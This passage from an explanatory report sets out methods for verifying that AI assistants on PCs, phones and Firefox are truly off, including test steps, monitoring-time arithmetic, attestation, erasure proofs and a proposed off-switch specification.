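1. List the services, scheduled tasks, sign-in entries, installed packages and provisioned packages on both PCs. Record the name, size and hash of each model file. (A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, so it changes if the file does.)
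2. Record a week of traffic with the assistant on, and note the times when someone uses it. This helps to identify the servers it contacts. If the assistant has a cloud agent, schedule a harmless daily task, such as an email to the test account.
3. Switch the assistant off on one PC, using only the control that the claim covers.
4. Make the lists again and compare them with the first set.
5. Restart the PC, leave it idle overnight and compare again.
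6. Create a new user account on the PC, sign in to it and compare again.
7. Record traffic for as long as the arithmetic in the next part requires.
8. Install the next monthly update, the next feature update and any updates to Office and the browser. Repeat the comparison and the traffic recording after each one.
9. From another device, check the vendor account for connected apps, active sign-ins, schedules and stored conversations. Check whether the daily email has stopped.
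10. Turn the assistant back on. If the equipment still detects nothing, it probably couldn't have detected a live agent earlier either.

For the first step, a tester can use the RemoveWindowsAI script as a checklist without running it. *Remove Windows AI takes care of all AI features in Windows 11* (Brinkmann, 2025) lists what the script changes. Besides the services, packages and tasks described earlier, the list includes IntegratedServicesRegionPolicySet.json, a Windows file containing policies for Copilot and Recall. The list changes as Microsoft adds features, so the tester should use the latest version.

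If the daily email arrives while both PCs are off, the cloud agent is still working. This check is useful because it doesn't require interpreting traffic.

| Level claimed | A result that would disprove it |
|---|---|
| Hidden | The assistant's icon, button or prompt appears |
| Stopped | One of its processes is running |
| Disabled | One of its processes starts after a restart, a sign-in or an idle period |
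| Removed | The program still opens, or one of its model files is still on the disk |
| Barred from return | The program or a model comes back after an update or in a new user account |
| Revoked | The daily email arrives, or a service accepts one of the agent's old tokens |
| Erased | Old conversations appear on another device or in a copy of the account's data |

A single failed test disproves the claim that an agent is off, but a pass applies only to the versions, settings and updates that the tester tried. Unexplained traffic may be ordinary telemetry, so it does not count as a failure on its own.

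The eighth step is slow because it requires waiting for an annual feature update. A tester can get an early indication by reinstalling Windows over itself while keeping files and apps, since this also sets up a new copy of the system. Test versions of the next feature update can also help, although Microsoft may change them before release.

### How long silence has to last

Suppose an agent is still live and contacts its maker at random, on average once a week. The chance of seeing no contact in *t* days is e<sup>−t/7</sup>. A one-week test would therefore miss the agent 37% of the time. A three-week test would miss it about 5% of the time, so a tester who wants a 95% chance of detecting it has to watch for 21 days.

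If the agent makes contact once a month on average, the same calculation gives 90 days. As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance of detection requires monitoring for three times the average gap between contacts.

| Average gap between contacts | Chance of silence for 2 days | Chance of silence for 21 days | Time needed for 95% detection | Time needed for 99% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 14% | Almost 0% | 3 days | 5 days |
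| 7 days | 75% | 5% | 21 days | 32 days |
| 30 days | 94% | 50% | 90 days | 138 days |

The two-day German test of DiagTrack was long enough because, at its usual interval, the service would have had about 190 chances to send data. If a program normally makes contact once a week, two days without contact would be very weak evidence that it is off.

Using more PCs can shorten the test. Watching three PCs for a week gives the same 21 days of observation as watching one PC for three weeks, provided the agents on them make contact independently. If the agent makes contact on a fixed weekly schedule, watching one PC for a week is enough.

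The chance that a silent PC is free of a live agent depends on how often the switch fails, as well as on the test's 95% chance of catching a live agent. If the switch fails on 10 PCs in 100, a 21-day test will miss about 0.5 live agents on average, so a silent PC has roughly a 0.6% chance of still having one. If it fails on 50 in 100, the chance is about 5%.

#### Why updates break the calculation

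The formula assumes that contact is equally likely on any day, which isn't true of an agent that returns only after an update. Such an agent could be silent for 90 or 300 days and then start again the day after a feature update, so no amount of monitoring before the update would reveal that it was going to return.

For such an agent, a test's reliability depends on how many updates it covers. Suppose each monthly update has a one-in-four chance of triggering a fault that restores the agent. The chance of missing the fault through *n* updates is 0.75<sup>n</sup>, which first drops below 5% at 11 updates, or nearly a year of testing. Testing more PCs helps if the fault affects them at random, but not if every PC responds to a given update in the same way.

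Server-side feature flags cause a similar problem, since a tester can't know in advance which PCs the vendor will choose, or when.

The calculation is also valid only if the tester can recognise a contact. A vendor that wanted to hide an agent's data could send it inside the encrypted connection that checks for updates. With such a vendor, even a year without a recognised contact would be little evidence that the agent is off.

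### Evidence from the device's security hardware

Many computers can produce a signed record of the software they have loaded. In measured boot, each program hashes the next one before starting it, and a security chip combines the hashes into a single value. In remote attestation, the chip signs that value so another computer can check it.

*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's technology for protecting virtual machines on cloud servers, explains one version of this. The processor adds each page of the virtual machine's starting memory to the total, along with the page's location and permissions. Changing one byte or loading the pages in a different order changes the total. The computer requesting the report can supply a random number for the processor to include, which proves the report is not an old copy.

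The record covers only startup. On an AMD machine of this kind, it normally leaves out files opened from disk after boot, code downloaded later and changes made while the machine is running. An agent is an ordinary program that usually starts after sign-in, so such a record could match whether or not the agent was running.

Other systems measure more. *TPM-Attest* (2026) describes a way to catch cheating in Linux games by measuring each file when a program loads it. This could reveal that an agent's program had started, but not that someone had inserted code into a program already in memory. *Extending Layered Attestation into ARM Application Run-Times* (2026) describes protected code meant to close that gap by measuring an app while it runs, even if the app becomes malicious. The app has to contain calls to this code, so an agent's developer would have to cooperate.

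The same program might be a local search tool or a working agent, depending on a setting or a message from a server, so even a complete record of loaded software would not show how it behaves. Attestation is therefore more useful for checking a claim that a component is absent than a claim that it is present but disabled.

The signature can also be trusted only if the chip is secure. According to *AMD SEV-SNP*, researchers used software alone to extract the secret from which some older AMD server processors derive their signing keys. With that secret, they could forge reports. AMD patched the flaw they exploited, but a verifier has to keep track of such discoveries.

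#### Knowing what the measured software is

A hash identifies a file but doesn't show what the file does. *SoK* (2025), a review of protected virtual machines, distinguishes components that outsiders can rebuild from closed-source ones. Outsiders can attest a component if they can rebuild it and get the same measurement. The hardware can still measure a closed-source component, but nobody outside the company can reproduce the result.

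Reproducible system images would solve that part of the problem. The vendor would publish the source code and build instructions, and anyone who followed them would get exactly the same files. Researchers could then look for the agent in the code, and attestation could show that a particular PC had loaded those files. Windows and large parts of macOS are closed-source, so this is a distant prospect for both. Reproducible images also wouldn't deal with feature flags, because two PCs with identical images can receive different instructions.

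A signed component manifest is more practical. The vendor lists every AI component with its version, hash and purpose, and signs an updated list with each release. The signature proves that the list came from the vendor and that nobody has altered it, but not that the list is complete. Microsoft's consumer page left out five of the nine AI components, and signing it would not have fixed that. But researchers could have compared the signed list with the files on a real PC and shown exactly what was missing.

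### Receipts, erasure proofs and hardware switches

A vendor could show that an agent had lost its cloud access by issuing a revocation receipt, a signed record of each credential and when the vendor's servers stopped accepting it. Users now mostly see an app disappear from a list, with no record of what happened to its tokens.

A tester who kept a copy of a token could check part of the receipt by trying to use the token again. A refusal would show that one service no longer accepted that token, but not that the agent had no others. If the company that runs the agent also hosts the mail, the agent may not need such a token.

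Proving that data is gone is harder. Researchers have developed proofs of secure erasure for small devices such as sensors. In the simplest kind, a trusted computer sends the device enough random data to fill its memory, then requests a result that the device can calculate only if it has stored all the random data. If the result is correct, the device had no room left for the old data.

*Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) tested seven of these methods on three cheap microcontrollers. Erasing between 2 and 8 kilobytes took from 1.3 to 31 seconds with the fastest settings for each method and device. The three methods with the strongest security proofs guaranteed erasure of only 90% of the memory. On a laptop with 500 GB of storage, the other 10% would be 50 GB, enough for several local language models.

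Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024) note in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* that a device can cheat many earlier methods by passing the calculation to another computer. They designed new methods that don't require the device to be isolated, partly by timing its replies so that it has no time to get help.

None of this suits an assistant on a laptop. The proof works by overwriting the memory, so it can't show that one model is gone without also erasing the user's photos. It also covers only one device, whereas a vendor may hold copies of a conversation on many servers and in backups. For cloud data, users still depend on the vendor's word, an auditor or a regulator.

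A hardware switch gives the simplest evidence. If it physically breaks the circuit to a microphone, no software can record through that microphone until someone flips it back. A mute key that only sends a request to software doesn't offer this protection, even if it lights up. People who can open the device or have its circuit diagram can check which kind they have.

A switch that cuts power to the Wi-Fi and Bluetooth radios stops the agent from sending anything through them. This is stronger than the ordinary off button on some iPhones, which leaves a Bluetooth chip running. But an agent with local models can keep working offline and send its data later, and a network cable or mobile connection may give it another route. Hardware switches are therefore good evidence about one sensor or connection, but not about the rest of the agent.

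### Firefox's single switch

Firefox's AI controls are the best available example of one switch meant to cover future features, although Firefox is a browser, not an operating system. Mozilla, which makes it, publishes Firefox's source code and many of its bug reports, so outsiders can see some of what went wrong.

An earlier Firefox setting didn't turn off every AI feature, though it looked like a master switch. In *browser.ml.enable doesn't control the control menu nor the sidebar's AI chatbot*, julienw reported that turning off the setting left the chatbot in both the sidebar and the right-click menu. People who wanted no AI were changing several hidden settings by hand.

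Mozilla announced the replacement in *AI controls are coming to Firefox* and released it with Firefox 148 in February 2026. According to Mozilla's *Block generative AI features with Firefox AI controls*, the switch is called "Block AI enhancements". While it is on, it blocks current features, hides prompts about them, and blocks new features by default. Users can still allow individual features, such as translation.

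Some users doubted that Firefox's switch for blocking AI features did much. Meem55, in *Is AI Block a cosmetic trick?*, noticed that the settings page promised only that users wouldn't "see" AI features. A Firefox product manager replied that the switch also deletes any local models Firefox has downloaded and withdraws the user's earlier consent to the features. In *Try out AI controls in Firefox (Nightly)*, the same manager explained that Firefox is installed without the models and downloads each one only when someone first uses the feature that needs it.

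Firefox's switch disables the AI features, removes their models, and keeps both from returning unless the user makes an exception. It doesn't remove the AI code in Firefox itself or delete the user's conversations with ChatGPT or another chatbot in the sidebar, which are stored in the user's account with the chatbot's provider.

#### What testing found

Mozilla found at least one gap before the release. Mardak (2026), in *blocking chatbot should also hide page entrypoint*, reported that blocking the chatbot left an "Ask AI" item in the page's right-click menu. A separate setting controlled that item, much as in the older bug. Mozilla fixed the problem within about a day, added automated tests and checked the fix in the test version of Firefox 148.

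According to sopsal's *Ensure enterprise policy and locale/region restrictions are respected for AI Controls settings*, testers also checked whether the new page respected an organisation's policies. The policies blocked every feature on the page except the one that writes descriptions of images in PDF files, which had no policy at the time.

Mozilla has since filled that gap. Mozilla's *AIControls* describes a policy, available from version 149.0.2, that can block all the listed features by default, including the PDF feature, and lock the choice. The policy had six categories of feature when eWeek's *Firefox 155 Expands AI, but Enterprise Controls Still Have Mobile Gaps* (2026) examined it in September. Mozilla's list now has eight, including the new categories of speech recognition and custom widgets, and the default setting applies to both additions.

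This is fairly good evidence that Mozilla adds new features to the switch as it promised, but it doesn't prove that each one stays off in practice. One of Mozilla's public tests, for an assistant called Smart Window, checks whether the settings page displays the right state, but not whether Firefox sends any data. A full test would turn on the switch in an old version, update Firefox, and look for new models, menu items and connections.

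Outsiders can run that test more easily on Firefox than on an iPhone. Quabeck (2026), in *Thin Line*, examined the switch by capturing and decrypting Firefox's traffic, without first having to break into a device.

#### What the switch leaves out

The switch doesn't cover what Mozilla calls traditional machine learning, such as systems that rank or classify things. It doesn't stop extensions from using other companies' AI services either. eWeek found no documented way for an organisation to enforce the controls on Android phones or iPhones, although individual users have similar settings there.

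A test of the computer would also miss part of Smart Window. According to Mozilla's *Smart Window Privacy Notice*, it infers the user's interests from their browsing, including browsing in ordinary windows, and by default does this on a Mozilla server. A user who blocks Smart Window can see it disappear from Firefox, but cannot see what happens to information already sent. In September, Mozilla's *Choose the level of AI integration in your browser with Firefox* described Smart Window as a beta for people in the US and Canada, so few users elsewhere should be affected so far.

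An operating system would be harder to cover with one switch than Firefox, because it has many more features and other companies' apps may depend on its models. Still, Firefox shows that a vendor can give new features a common default, and that mistakes in doing so are fairly easy to find and fix.

### A minimum specification

Pureinfotech proposed a master switch for Windows, modeled on Firefox. The specification proposed below goes further, because several of the failures in earlier sections involved accounts, editions and updates that such a switch might not cover. Each requirement responds to at least one documented problem.

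| Requirement | Problem it responds to |
|---|---|
| One switch covers current and future agents, with exceptions only if the user chooses them | The old Copilot policy did not control the new Copilot app |
| The choice survives updates; if the vendor can't carry it over, the feature starts off | Updates turned Apple Intelligence back on for some users |
| Every edition has the switch | Microsoft's policies for the Settings agent and connectors don't support Windows Home or Pro |
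| "Off" also stops background programs and new model downloads | Browsers download deleted models again |
| The vendor publishes a full list of components, including shared and cloud parts | Microsoft's consumer page described fewer AI components than its update list |
| The user can end cloud access and delete schedules in the same place | An uninstalled agent can keep renewing its tokens, and Gemini Spark resumes paused schedules |
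| The vendor offers to delete stored data and gives a date by which it will be gone | Microsoft keeps some agent logs and screenshots for "limited periods" |
| Independent testers can read the traffic of a test device | Leith had to use old iPhones that could still be jailbroken |

The switch does not have to delete shared files, as long as the agent can't run. An owner who wants the disk space back would need a separate removal option, like Recall's.

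The last requirement is risky because anything that lets a tester read traffic could also help an attacker. A vendor could allow such access only on special devices that contain no personal data, or only in a mode that first erases the device. Testers would then need to compare the special device with one from a shop, in case the two behave differently.

Users and administrators could check most of the other requirements without the vendor's help. The main exceptions are data deletion and whatever the vendor does on its own servers.

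### Objections to the specification

#### Few people would use it

*Trust is earned. Consent is asked. AI skipped both* (Enzor-DeMeo, 2026) gives the best evidence that such a switch may not be worth the effort. Enzor-DeMeo, Mozilla's chief executive, reports that about 1% of Firefox users turned AI off completely in the months after the switch appeared, and that 3% turned off particular features. A vendor could reasonably ask why it should test every new feature against a setting that so few people use.

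Enzor-DeMeo draws the opposite conclusion, that an off-switch matters even to people who don't use it. This is partly self-interested, because Mozilla promotes Firefox as the browser that gives users a choice. But the percentage is a poor measure of demand on other systems. Firefox's features were already optional, so many people who disliked them had little reason to use the switch. And on an operating system with a billion users, 1% would be ten million people.

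A vendor could start with the requirements that should take little work, such as extending an existing policy to Windows Pro. A full list of components and a reliable cloud control would take continuing work.

#### It could weaken security

Turning off AI could leave owners less protected if the switch also blocked updates or disabled the machine learning that detects malware and spam. The specification avoids the first problem by letting the vendor update a component that is off, and it treats an update as a failure only if it turns the component on.

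The second problem depends on what counts as AI. Enzor-DeMeo points out that the word has no agreed definition, and Mozilla's line between generative AI and older machine learning is partly a matter of judgement. A clearer test for agents is whether the software can act on the user's files, settings or accounts. The vendor would still have to list some exceptions, such as malware scanners that can delete files, but there should be far fewer than for "AI" as a whole.

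#### Shared components make "off" ambiguous

If another feature is using a local model that it shares with the agent, the model's process could still appear in the process list after the agent is switched off, and a tester could mistake this for a failure. The vendor can name the features that still use the model, and the tester can turn those off too to see whether the process stops.

This will not satisfy organisations that ban the model files themselves. For them, a system with a removable model is better than one with a well-documented switch.

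#### A passed test could mislead people

The most serious objection is that a test could give false assurance. A user who sees a label such as "verified off" may stop checking, or may put confidential files on a PC when they would otherwise have kept them elsewhere. The next update could make the result out of date within a month, and the test can't detect most of what happens on the vendor's servers.

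A published result would be more useful if it stated the build, the date, the level of "off" tested, the number of days watched and the updates installed, and if it expired when the next feature update arrived. "Copilot stayed uninstalled through three monthly updates" is less reassuring than a green tick, but readers can tell what it covers.

Even a carefully worded result is not enough for a journalist protecting a source, or anyone else with reason to fear deliberate deception. They are better off keeping sensitive files on a computer that never had the agent and does not connect to a network.
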